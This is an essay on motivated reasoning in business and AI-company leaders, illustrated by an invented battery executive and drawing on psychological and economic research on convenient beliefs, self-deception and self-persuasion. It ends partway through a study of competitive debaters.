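# Motivated reasoning in executives and AI company leaders

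## What motivated reasoning is, and the rival explanations of a convenient belief

Motivated reasoning happens when a person's wish for a particular conclusion pushes their reasoning towards it. The person usually thinks they are weighing the evidence fairly. Psychologists have described it in people judging their own health, talents and politics, and observers often suspect it in business leaders whose opinions suit their business. Leaders of AI companies attract this suspicion because some of them call the technology dangerous but conclude that their own firm should keep building it. Motivated reasoning is only one of several ways a leader could arrive at that view.

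An invented case helps to tell them apart. Helen Ward runs a company that makes batteries for houses. Before the launch of a new model, her engineers ran 200 units at high temperature, and four overheated, though none caught fire. The cooling fan in the test chamber had failed for part of the run, and the engineers disagree about whether the fan or a flaw in the cells caused the overheating. Repeating the test would take three months. With that delay, the company would lose a contract expected to bring its first profit, and Ward would lose her bonus. She takes the report home, reads it twice, and concludes that the fan is to blame and the launch should go ahead. She sincerely believes this and would put the battery in her own house.

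A *convenient belief* is one that serves the interests of the person or firm holding it, whether or not it is true. Ward now holds one, though Ward may well be right that the fan is to blame.

Ward read the report with two kinds of goal. An *accuracy goal* is a wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and Ward has one because a house fire could ruin the company. A *directional goal* is a wish to reach one particular conclusion, and she has one of these too because she wants a launch. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), counted reasoning under either goal as motivated. Most researchers now use the term only when the directional goal dominates, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a 2025 review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller. The review also treats the two goals as separate, so one person can hold both strongly. Ward's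 wish for a launch may therefore have affected her reasoning even though her fear of fires was real.

The wish doesn't have to be about money, either. Kunda counted any preference about the outcome. Some later writers think a material interest matters only to the extent that it affects a person's idea of who they are. Hutmacher and colleagues leave that question open. If those later writers are right, the bonus may matter less to Ward than her picture of herself as someone who does not sell dangerous products. Because she approved the design, that picture is easiest to keep if the battery is safe.

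A person adopts a desired belief only if they can build a justification that seems reasonable to them, a limit called the *plausibility constraint*. If sixty units had burned while the fan was running, Ward would have found no such justification and would have delayed the launch, however much she wanted the contract. With four hot units and a broken fan, she can build one. Hutmacher and colleagues report that motivated reasoning seems to be most common where information is ambiguous, because such information is easier to interpret in the way a person wants.

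Ward does not notice that her wishes are affecting her reasoning. She remembers the fan and an earlier model that came through a similar scare, but not the supplier who warned her about the cells last spring. She also does not realize that she would never have asked about the fan if all 200 units had stayed cool. This is the *illusion of objectivity*, the reasoner's mistaken impression that their wishes did not affect which evidence and standards they used. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe an accompanying blind spot in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, which is that people see others as more prone to bias than themselves. Ward might suspect a rival's chief executive of fooling himself over the same test report. Asking her whether her wishes swayed her would not help much, because a fair reasoner and a motivated one would both sincerely answer no.

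### Lying and confirmation bias

If the batteries later catch fire, Ward will have told her customers something false, but she will not have lied, because she believed what she said. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a liar states what she believes to be false and intends her listener to believe it. By that definition, if Ward had privately blamed the cells and told customers that the fan was at fault, she would have been lying even if the fan turned out to be at fault.

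*Confirmation bias* is harder to separate from motivated reasoning. It means favouring what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they wish to keep, from an unmotivated one, in which they treat evidence one-sidedly although they have no stake in the answer. Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning favour different conclusions when someone expects bad news. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, give the example of Donald Trump's supporters before the 2016 US election, many of whom may have thought that Hillary Clinton would win. For them, a poll that put Clinton ahead would have been unwelcome but expected. Likewise, if Ward had expected the battery to fail, confirmation bias would have favoured delay, while her wishes would still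 have favoured launch. In fact she both expected and wanted it to pass. Most executives are probably in the same position with their own products, so one cannot tell from their conclusions alone which tendency was at work.

### Four explanations

The first explanation of Ward's evening is that *motivated reasoning* produced her belief. On this account, she wanted the launch, her desire for it affected what she recalled and how hard she questioned the result, and she would have read the same report differently if her interests had been different. The last condition, which matters most, is a claim about cause, and the convenience of her belief is not enough to establish it.

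Ward may instead have reached her view by *honest updating*, which means changing a belief because of evidence and prior beliefs, with no push from what one wants. Perhaps in twenty years around test chambers she has seen many failed fans and few flawed cells. An engineer with the same experience and no bonus would then have reached the same view. Honest updating can still produce a false belief, since fair reasoning from incomplete evidence often goes wrong.

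Outsiders, though, hear what Ward says and never observe what she believes. She may be engaging in *strategic speech*, which is saying what serves one's interests whether or not one believes it. It includes lies and statements that mislead without being false. If Ward doubts the cells but tells the house builder only that none of the 200 units caught fire, she misleads the builder with a true statement. Philosophers call this paltering, and on the traditional definition it is not lying. Insincerity can also vary in degree when a speaker is uncertain, as Marsili discusses in *Lying and Insincerity*. If Ward is 70 per cent confident but says she is sure, her statement falls somewhere between candour and a lie.

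Nickerson uses lawyers to distinguish strategic speech from self-persuasion. An attorney knowingly builds a one-sided case as part of the job, whereas a person with confirmation bias builds one without being aware of it. Nickerson concedes that the distinction is hard to make in practice. After a week of preparing arguments for her board, Ward may be unable to tell which of them she found convincing before she started.

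In *selection*, people who already hold a convenient belief come to fill a post, so nobody has to change their mind. Suppose that Ward, as a university researcher with nothing to sell, argued for years that chamber tests exaggerate the danger of batteries. The company's board then hired her over two candidates who would have repeated any doubtful test. People who share her view may also be more likely to apply for such a job, since those who think the product is dangerous tend to look for work elsewhere. Her belief suits the firm because it led the firm to hire her or led her to apply. Selection does not explain how she first formed the belief, which may have come from good evidence, bad evidence or an earlier wish.

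Several of these explanations can be true of one person. A board may pick an optimist, her stake in the company may then make her more optimistic, and she may tell customers she is certain when she is only fairly confident. Ward may also weigh this test fairly against a trust in the cells that she talked herself into two years ago. Her updating would then be honest, but her conclusion would still depend partly on her wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues note that judging new evidence in light of old evidence is sound only if one acquired the old evidence rationally. They think it likely that biased judgements usually come from desires and prior beliefs together. They warn researchers against assuming undemonstrated motives and against ignoring motives altogether.

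### The dispute over motives

Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that once the mind has adopted an opinion, either because it is generally accepted or because it is pleasing, it draws everything else into agreement with it. He treated the two cases alike. Psychologists in the 1950s put more weight on motives. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) held that contradictory thoughts cause discomfort, which a person relieves by changing one of them. On that theory, an executive who kept assuring customers of something she doubted would feel pressure to believe it, so a claim she first made for strategic reasons could become a sincere belief. Fritz Heider (1958) proposed that motives also affect how people explain the causes of events. In the 1970s critics replied that every finding attributed to motives could be explained without them. They argued that people draw flattering conclusions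 because those conclusions seem more plausible given what they already believe. Both sides could account for any experiment, and by the 1980s some theorists had decided that the dispute could not be resolved, at least in research on how people explain events.

Kunda replied in 1990 that the controversy had lasted partly because researchers had neglected how a wish could work through ordinary thinking. She proposed that directional goals affect which memories and rules of inference a person calls up. This one process could explain a wide range of findings, whereas the critics needed a new assumption for many of them, and she judged the view that motives play no part untenable. But she conceded that wanting a conclusion and merely expecting it may both lead a person to ask whether it is true and look first for signs that it is, and that the two may work the same way from then on. That possibility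 keeps the dispute alive. Thirty-five years later, Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust but still list separating desires from prior beliefs among the field's unsolved problems.

### Updating on evidence

Arithmetic shows why the separation is so difficult. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, the calculation is one multiplication:

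odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a positive medical test, it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

Suppose that before the test Ward gave the cells a 20 per cent chance of a dangerous flaw, and that a result like hers, four hot units and a failed fan, has a probability of 0.6 if the cells are flawed and 0.2 if they are sound. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the odds of a flaw rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If Ward's rule is to delay any launch when the risk of a flaw exceeds one third, she should delay this one.

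She could decide to launch in two ways. If her experience had honestly led her to start at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, honest updating with the same likelihood ratio of 3 would bring her to odds of 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. Or she could start at 20 per cent and persuade herself that a dead fan overheats sound batteries quite often, so that the result has a probability of 0.45 even if the cells are fine. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 0.6 / 0.45, or 4/3, and the odds would become 1 to 3, or 25 per cent again. This second way is motivated reasoning if her wish for the contract raised her estimate from 0.2 to 0.45. If something else raised it, the new estimate is an ordinary error or a fair one.

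Scientists often design experiments so that everyone knows the two probabilities in the ratio, and any remaining disagreement must come from the starting odds. Ward has no such experiment, because nobody has measured how often a chamber with a dead fan overheats sound batteries. An engineer could defend a rate of either 0.2 or 0.45.

An outsider who wants to know why Ward believes in her battery can use the same rule. The better evidence fits one hypothesis than its competitors, the more "diagnostic" it is, in Nickerson's term. Ward's public assurance that the battery is safe is about equally likely under all four explanations, so it hardly favours any of them. A private message in which she blames the cells would point strongly to strategic speech, and an article from her university years would point to selection. Evidence that distinguishes motivated reasoning from honest updating is harder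 to find. If the same chamber, with the same broken fan, had produced a clean result last year and Ward had accepted it without question, her acceptance would be more likely under motivated reasoning, but perhaps not much more, because a person who honestly expected a pass would also look harder at a failure.

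## The view that people believe what they want only when they can justify it

Helen Ward would never have asked about the fan if her batteries had stayed cool, yet she feels she judged the test fairly. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning explains how both can be true. In her view, the plausibility constraint leads people to look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer. Their wish affects which memories they recall, which new theories they form, and which rules of inference they apply as they build it.

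On the evening Ward read the report, her reasoning might have gone like this. Because she wants to launch, she asks herself whether the fan caused the overheating. She remembers an earlier model that came through a similar scare before she remembers the supplier's warning. She combines that memory with what she knows about airflow and theorizes that a dead fan leaves hot spots in the corners of the chamber. She also decides that four units out of 200 are too few to show a pattern. Distrusting small numbers is a good rule, but she did not think of it when a smaller test went well last year. She then imagines explaining all this to an engineer with no stake in the company, and the explanation sounds convincing. A careful person might take any one of these steps. Ward's conclusion is biased because she has used only part of what she knows, and she could have used the rest to argue against launching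 if she had wanted to.

### Memories, theories and rules

The most direct evidence for a biased memory search comes from Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong (1990). They led some students to think that extraversion was desirable and others that introversion was, then asked both groups for memories of their own behaviour. Students led to see introversion as desirable listed more introverted memories and were more likely to list one first. In a second study, such students were also quicker to produce introverted memories and slower to produce extraverted ones. The two results support each other. Students who wanted to impress the experimenter might have chosen to report flattering memories, but would have found it harder to control how fast the memories came. Emotion might have changed their speed, but would not easily explain why they recalled more memories of one kind.

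People also invent theories that make a desired conclusion easier to defend. Klein and Kunda (1989) showed participants a man who got a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Participants who expected to be his partner in a trivia game rated his knowledge of history higher than those who expected to play against him. The expected opponents thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more, and both beliefs make a perfect score less impressive. Kunda put particular weight on experiments of this type. The researchers randomly assigned the man to be a partner or an opponent, and his role gave no information about his ability, so the participants' earlier beliefs cannot easily explain the difference. Later experimenters used the same logic with randomly assigned payoffs.

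The evidence on rules of inference is weaker. Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a puzzle in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learn how reliable the witness is and how likely the cab was to be green before the witness's report. Most people ignore this prior probability, although it should affect their answer. Participants who were asked to answer as the green cab company's lawyer did use it, and when green cabs were rare they gave much lower estimates of the chance that the cab was green. They may have searched for a rule that helped their client. But Kunda pointed out that the role may have made them think harder instead, and that the experiment could not show whether they would also have used the prior probability when it hurt the client. Playing a lawyer is also closer to saying what helps a client than to wanting something to be true.

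In 1987 Kunda tested how people judge scientific evidence that threatens them. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, the amount they consumed made no difference. The men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine as the women, so if heavy consumers doubted the article only because they already thought caffeine was safe, men who consumed a lot should have doubted it too.

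Sherman and Kunda (1989) then varied the conclusion. Participants read a detailed description of a study showing either that caffeine made a serious disease progress, which threatened heavy consumers, or that it held the disease back, which threatened light consumers. Threatened readers listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods as less sound, including the sample size and the prestige of the research institution. They still recognized which parts of the study were stronger than others, but they rated all of them somewhat lower, as one would expect of people who read carefully and wanted the study to be wrong.

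### Two standards of evidence

In 1991, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich argued that people test a claim differently depending on whether they want to believe it. If they do, they in effect ask "Can I believe this?", and the answer is usually yes because almost any claim has some evidence for it. When a claim is unwelcome, they ask "Must I believe this?" The answer is often no, because almost any evidence has some flaw.

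Both questions are reasonable. American courts use a similar pair of standards, convicting a defendant only if guilt is proven beyond reasonable doubt but finding against the same person in a civil case if the claim is more likely true than not. People who switch between the standards according to what they want are still using a reasonable one each time, which helps explain why they feel objective. They don't always feel that way, though. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports that people can notice this kind of bias in themselves and approve of it when their motive is moral.

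*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) tested the two questions with a logic puzzle that only about 20 per cent of people usually solve. In the original version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule that every vowel is paired with an even number. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break it, and overlook the 7. Someone looking for exceptions to the rule should do better than someone looking for examples of it.

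Dawson and colleagues gave 44 Cornell students a questionnaire that sorted them clearly into people with high or low "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then tested a supposed scientific hypothesis that everyone with high lability, or everyone with low lability, in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early. The four cards showed a man with low lability, a man with high lability, an early death and a late death. Among students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46 per cent chose the right two cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Almost everyone picked the card for the lability type in the hypothesis, so the difference came from the late-death card, which people usually overlook.

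A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes that the students supplied. Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent solved the puzzle, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else. Students testing a positive stereotype about their own group did no better than outsiders, so familiarity with the group does not explain the difference. Disbelief might explain some of it, because earlier researchers had found that people do somewhat better on the puzzle when they already suspect that the rule is false. A woman testing "All women are bad drivers" may know several women who drive well, in which case she would look for an exception because she expected to find one as well as because she wanted to.

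The students who reasoned best in these experiments were those who wanted a particular answer. Offering people money does little to improve their performance on the puzzle; they try hard and still get it wrong. An executive's sharp criticism of an unwelcome report may therefore be sound. Detecting bias would require checking whether the same executive criticizes a welcome report just as sharply.

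### When people stop looking

The two standards also affect how long people keep looking for evidence. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 with a fake medical test, which the psychologist Dan Gilbert describes in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that would supposedly reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result.

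In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez asked participants to judge a student's intelligence from cards they turned over one at a time, stopping whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information on the cards was damning. Participants who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student kept going, apparently looking for something good.

The saliva test has a weakness that Kunda had noted in earlier experiments with a fictitious enzyme deficiency. College students tend to think they are healthier than average, so if green meant healthy, a student both expected and wanted the strip to change. The experiment with the student's record avoids this problem, although people who like someone may also expect to find good things about them.

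A small calculation shows how much an uneven stopping point can matter. Suppose Ward orders a series of independent reports on her cells, each with a two-in-three chance of being right. She would like to believe the cells are sound, but they are flawed. She accepts that they are sound as soon as favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by one, but rejects the claim only when unfavourable reports are ahead by three.

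Let *p* be the chance that she ends up accepting the false claim when the count is level, *q* the chance when unfavourable reports are one ahead, and *r* the chance when they are two ahead. The next report is favourable with probability 1/3, so:

p = 1/3 + (2/3)q

q = (1/3)p + (2/3)r

r = (1/3)q

The last equation has only one term because another unfavourable report would end the search with a rejection. Putting the third equation into the second gives q = (3/7)p, and putting that into the first gives p = 7/15, or 47 per cent. Ward comes to believe something false almost half the time, although she never misreads a report and most of the reports are right.

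If she required a lead of three in either direction, her chance of accepting the false claim would fall to 1 in 9. In general, if she accepts at a lead of *a* and rejects at a lead of *b*, she accepts a false claim with probability (k^b − 1) / (k^(a+b) − 1), where the odds that a report is right are *k* to 1. So *k* is 2 when reports are right two times in three, and 9 when they are right nine times in ten.

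| Ward's rule | Reports right 2 times in 3 | Reports right 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at a lead of 1, reject at a lead of 3 | 47% | 11% |
| Accept at a lead of 3, reject at a lead of 3 | 11% | 0.14% |

The uneven rule adds 36 percentage points to her chance of a false belief when reports are weak and 11 when they are strong. Measured in percentage points, then, biased standards do more harm when the evidence is weak. But the relative increase is larger when the evidence is strong, because the uneven rule makes the error about 81 times as likely with strong reports and about four times as likely with weak ones. Good evidence makes false beliefs rare, but the uneven rule causes most of those that still occur.

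The calculation also shows that an outsider learns little from hearing that Ward looked into the claim and was satisfied. With the weaker reports and the uneven rule, she would accept the claim 14 times in 15 if it were true and 7 times in 15 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so her acceptance is no stronger evidence than a single favourable report. Under the even rule, the ratio would be 8.

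An uneven stopping point does not prove that a wish caused it, though. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* distinguishes two reasons people gather less information before a desirable judgement. They may start out closer to the desirable conclusion, or each piece of desirable evidence may move them further. Starting closer can also be justified by experience. Suppose that experience has given Ward odds of 2 to 1 that the cells are sound, and that she wants odds of 4 to 1 before she decides either way. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, one favourable report takes her to 4 to 1, while it takes three unfavourable ones to reach 1 to 4. She would follow the same rule as before while demanding equal certainty on both sides. To call her biased, one would have to know where her starting odds came from.

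### How far a wish can go

Two experiments suggest that people cannot believe whatever they like about themselves. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong selected students who were clearly extraverted or clearly introverted, and praised one of the two traits to them. Both groups moved some way towards the praised trait, but in every condition the extraverts still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Dunning, Story and Tan (1989) told students that either social skills or task skills led to success in business. The students raised their ratings of themselves on the skills that supposedly mattered, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

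People can more easily justify believing what they want when the words involved are vague. Most people consider themselves above average on many traits, which they can do without contradiction if each defines the trait to suit their own strengths. One person may think of sensitivity as noticing when friends are upset, and another as being moved by music. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) found that people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on traits with a plain meaning. The tendency shrank when the researchers gave people a specific definition to use. Similarly, a firm might find it easier to describe itself as "responsible" if it has never written down what would count as irresponsible.

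People also need some information to support the belief they want. Berscheid and colleagues (1976) showed participants a taped discussion among three people, one of whom each participant expected to date. Participants liked their expected date more than the other two. Omoto and Borgida (1988) did not find this effect among white men who expected to date a white woman, but they had told the men little about her except preferences such as her favourite foods and colours. Kunda suggested that the men had too little information to form a flattering view of her. Her suggestion fits the theory, but it rests on a comparison between separate experiments that differed in other ways.

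Gilovich (1983) found something similar among sports fans. After a defeat, fans usually lost some faith in their team. When he reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, their faith recovered, and they thought the team more likely to win a rematch. The winning team's fans took little notice of the fluke. The losing team's fans needed an excuse to keep their opinion, and they did not seem to invent one when nothing in the game provided it. Ward's broken fan gives her a similar excuse. The two sets of fans may also have started with different beliefs about their teams, so the study is better evidence that the need for justification limits what people believe than that wishes influence it.

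Wanting to be accurate does not necessarily make it harder for people to justify the conclusion they prefer. Researchers have often reduced hasty errors by telling people, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgements. The warning does not work if it comes afterwards. But those studies mostly involved people who had no preference about the answer. Kunda suspected that when people also want a particular conclusion, more serious consequences for being wrong might worsen the bias by giving them more reason to work on the justification. Nobody had seriously tested this when she wrote. If Kunda was right, Ward's fear of a house fire could have led her to make a more elaborate case for the fan, but not a more honest one.

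Telling people to be fair does not seem to help much either. In Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), people judged research more harshly when it contradicted their views on a political question. Asking them to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but the bias disappeared when they were asked what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite. Kunda inferred that people either do not notice that they favour evidence for the idea they are testing or think it is acceptable to reason that way. The useful question for Ward would have been whether she would trust a clean result from a chamber with a broken fan.

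### The dissonance experiments

Much of the evidence in Kunda's review came from a line of research that has since been questioned. In an *induced-compliance* experiment, researchers get people to argue for something they oppose, or praise something they did not enjoy, and then measure their opinion of it. In the classic example, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had participants do a boring task and then describe it as enjoyable in return for a small or a large payment. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicted that the small payment would change more minds. A large payment is reason enough to say something one does not believe, but someone paid very little has to relieve the discomfort of having said it, such as by deciding that the task was fairly enjoyable.

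On a scale from −5 to 5, people who had not praised the task to others rated it about −0.45, while those who had praised it for the small payment rated it 1.35. Kunda noted that 1.35 was modest for people who had called the task "very enjoyable" and "a lot of fun", since believing their own praise would have relieved their discomfort most completely. She thought their memory of the task kept them from rating it higher. In other experiments, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but remained opposed.

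Later researchers usually varied choice instead of payment. They reminded some participants that they were free to refuse and simply told others to go ahead, and they reported that attitudes changed mainly among those who felt free. This led to a revised theory, which Kunda adopted. It holds that people who freely do something with foreseeable bad consequences have a directional goal, which is to avoid concluding that they have been foolish, and they achieve it by deciding that they agree with what they did. Kunda also used the effect of choice to answer a rival explanation, that the extreme position people had argued for pulled their own position towards it. She reasoned that if this were the only cause, attitudes should also change when people had no choice.

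Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, found that they do. The researchers modelled their study on a 1983 experiment that had reported a very large effect with only ten people in each group. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At most sites, one group wrote arguments for raising tuition fees after being reminded that they could refuse, and a second group was told to write the same arguments. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other university policies for a committee to consider. All three groups then rated their agreement with higher fees from 1 to 9.

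Students who had felt free to refuse gave an average rating of 2.60, and those who had written on instruction gave 2.66, a negligible difference of −0.03 standard deviations. The reminder had nevertheless made students feel much freer to decline. Both groups favoured higher fees slightly more than the students who had written about other policies, who averaged 2.14. The difference between that group and the students who had felt free to refuse was 0.26 standard deviations. Results did not vary significantly between laboratories, some of which had produced the classic effect in the past.

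Writing the arguments changed attitudes a little, and freedom to refuse made no difference. One of several explanations Vaidis and colleagues consider is that the conflict between what people think and what they write is enough to cause dissonance, as Festinger first proposed. Students who argued for higher fees did report feeling more conflicted and uncomfortable. But among those who had been free to refuse, the more uncomfortable ones were less favourable to higher fees. If they had changed their minds to relieve discomfort, one would expect the opposite. The researchers are cautious about this result because they did not design the study to examine emotions.

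Alternatively, the students may have persuaded themselves. Anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them good, even without wanting to agree. In the same way, an executive who has to write the public case for a company policy could come to believe it a little more. That belief would be convenient, but it would have begun as strategic speech and need not involve motivated reasoning.

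The replication undermines Kunda's idea that people in these experiments changed their minds to avoid feeling foolish. It also removes her answer to the rival explanation, since attitudes moved just as much when people had no choice. A third argument is now less secure. Kunda believed that research on physical arousal had settled whether motives were involved in dissonance, because people's attitudes did not change when they had taken a tranquillizer, and changed less when they blamed their arousal on something else. Vaidis and colleagues did not repeat those experiments, which used the same general method, often with only about 20 people in each group. But that method now looks much less dependable.

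The rest of the account does not depend on choice. No one in the trivia game, the caffeine studies or the logic puzzle had to argue against their own views, and those experiments still suggest that people search, theorize and criticize in ways that favor the conclusions they want. The new data also fit the plausibility constraint, since students who had just argued for higher fees remained firmly against them. But the surviving evidence is not especially strong by current standards. The logic-puzzle experiments had 44 and 80 participants, and nobody has repeated most of the memory studies on a scale close to the tuition study's. Kunda wrote in 1990 that the case for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad", and she was more confident that wishes affect conclusions than that she had identified how.

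## The economists' view: convenient beliefs have benefits and costs

Kunda explained how a wish could lead Helen Ward to blame the fan. Economists have asked what she gains from this belief and what would make her give it up. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) compare beliefs to goods and assets, which people acquire, enjoy and defend. They argue that people trade off a belief's accuracy against its other benefits, usually without being aware of it.

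If Ward believed the battery's cells were sound, she would worry less in the months before the results come in from customers' houses, keep her good opinion of herself, find it easier to keep working long hours on the launch, and sound more convincing to her board. Only the last of these benefits depends on an audience. Unflattering beliefs can be useful too. A student who needs a reason to study may decide that a good mark on the last exam came from luck and easy questions.

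People protect a valued belief in several ways. Some avoid the evidence. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, decline a free and accurate test. Others see the warning signs but explain them away or forget them. Store managers, for example, seem to forget their own poor results. People can also create evidence for what they want to believe. Bénabou and Tirole mention patients who push themselves through difficult activities to prove to themselves that nothing is wrong. Ward might install the battery in her own house and then take her willingness to do it as a sign that the battery is safe.

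It may seem impossible to hide something from oneself, since one would have to know it in order to hide it. Bénabou (2017), in *Croyances Individuelles*, a set of lectures, answers that knowing that one forgets selectively is different from knowing what one has forgotten. Charles Darwin knew he had this habit, and he wrote down facts that contradicted his theories at once because he had found that they slipped his mind more easily than favourable ones. Suppose that 80 per cent of Ward's models pass their tests and that she puts half of the failures out of her mind. When she later remembers no failure for a particular model, the chance that it passed is

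0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.89

So even if she knows about her habit and corrects for it perfectly, she will be 89 per cent confident in a model that failed, and if she did not know about it, she would be certain.

### What a mistake costs

Beliefs also guide decisions, so a false belief can lead to a harmful decision. Bénabou and Tirole therefore expect people to distort a belief more when being wrong would do them little harm. The usual example is voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a mistaken opinion about economic policy does a voter almost no harm, although friends may penalize some opinions. Bénabou adds that distortion is more likely when people will learn the truth only in the distant future.

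Bénabou and Tirole keep a weak version of Kunda's plausibility constraint. They think self-deception needs some ambiguity, but that a very thin excuse will often do. They add that bias also depends on how much a mistake would hurt the believer. Two executives might read the same report about a broken fan, one with all her savings in the company and the other retiring next month. Both could build the same justification, but if they want the launch equally, the economists would expect the one who is retiring to be more biased. Kunda suspected that high stakes might worsen the bias, whereas the economists' view implies that they should reduce it.

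*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to a good future but make worse decisions when they are too optimistic. In the model, a little optimism typically gives people noticeably more pleasure and barely worsens their decisions, because someone whose beliefs are almost right will make almost the right decision. The harm becomes serious only as the error grows.

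An invented illustration shows how this works. Let *d* be the amount by which Ward distorts her estimate of the chance that the cells are sound. The benefit is *s·d*, so each extra point of optimism is worth the same to her. The cost is *k·d²*/2, so doubling the distortion makes the cost four times as large. Her net gain is

s·d − k·d²/2

This is largest when one more point of optimism adds as much cost as benefit. The extra benefit is always *s* and the extra cost is *k·d*, so the best distortion for her is *d = s/k*. With *s* = 0.2 and *k* = 1, she overestimates the chance that the cells are sound by 20 percentage points. If mistakes do her four times as much harm, so that *k* = 4, she overestimates it by 5 points. Whenever *s* is above zero, she distorts at least a little, because the first small step away from the truth adds almost no cost.

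Now suppose that *k* = 4 is the full cost of a mistake, but Ward bears only a quarter of it and her customers bear the rest. She still gets the whole benefit of the belief but faces a cost of *k* = 1, so her distortion rises from 5 points to 20. The total cost rises sixteenfold, from 0.005 to 0.08. Her benefit is 0.04 and her share of the cost is 0.02, so she is better off, while her customers lose 0.06. This can be true even if Ward cares about her customers and sincerely believes that they are safe.

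Nobody can measure *s* and *k* for a real executive. Some executives would lose a lot by being wrong. A house fire could end Ward's career and make her shares worthless. But the voting example suggests that even the risk of disaster may give people little reason to correct a belief if their own choices hardly affect whether the disaster happens. If Ward thinks that a competitor would sell an equally risky battery anyway, she has less to lose by being wrong about her own. She may be right about the competitor, but she also has a reason to want to believe it.

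### Convincing oneself in order to convince others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. A liar may hesitate or fidget, but someone who believes what they are saying has nothing to conceal. People who have to argue for something also tend to come to believe it, which researchers call *self-persuasion*. If Trivers was right, an executive who spends her days reassuring investors has a reason to believe what she tells them.

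In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the idea with 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing interviewers face to face that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with a small prize for accuracy. Half of the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. Those who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0 per cent, and the others averaged 57.8 per cent.

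That difference of 4.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, was not statistically significant if the researchers left out one very pessimistic person in the comparison group. But when they repeated this part of the experiment with 400 more people, they found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether confidence helped. Before the interviews, each interviewee received a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so some people became more or less confident by chance. Interviewees then told each interviewer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. When an interviewee's private confidence rose by one point, interviewers raised their own estimate by about 0.32 points. Part of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number the interviewee stated, so interviewers seem to have responded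 to something in the interviewee's manner as well. Some interviewers had a short lesson in detecting lies, which might have shown whether wary listeners are harder to persuade, but very few people in those sessions received a misleading hint, so the results are hard to interpret.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when people tried to persuade others in writing. Participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, sought information in ways that brought more flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as their confidence grew. The effect on confidence was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

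Executives have far more practice at persuasion than most participants in laboratory experiments. Competitive debaters are a closer comparison. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 of them at four international tournaments. The organizers randomly assigned each team to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and the probability that teams on their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. They could win prizes for accuracy on both questions. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion.

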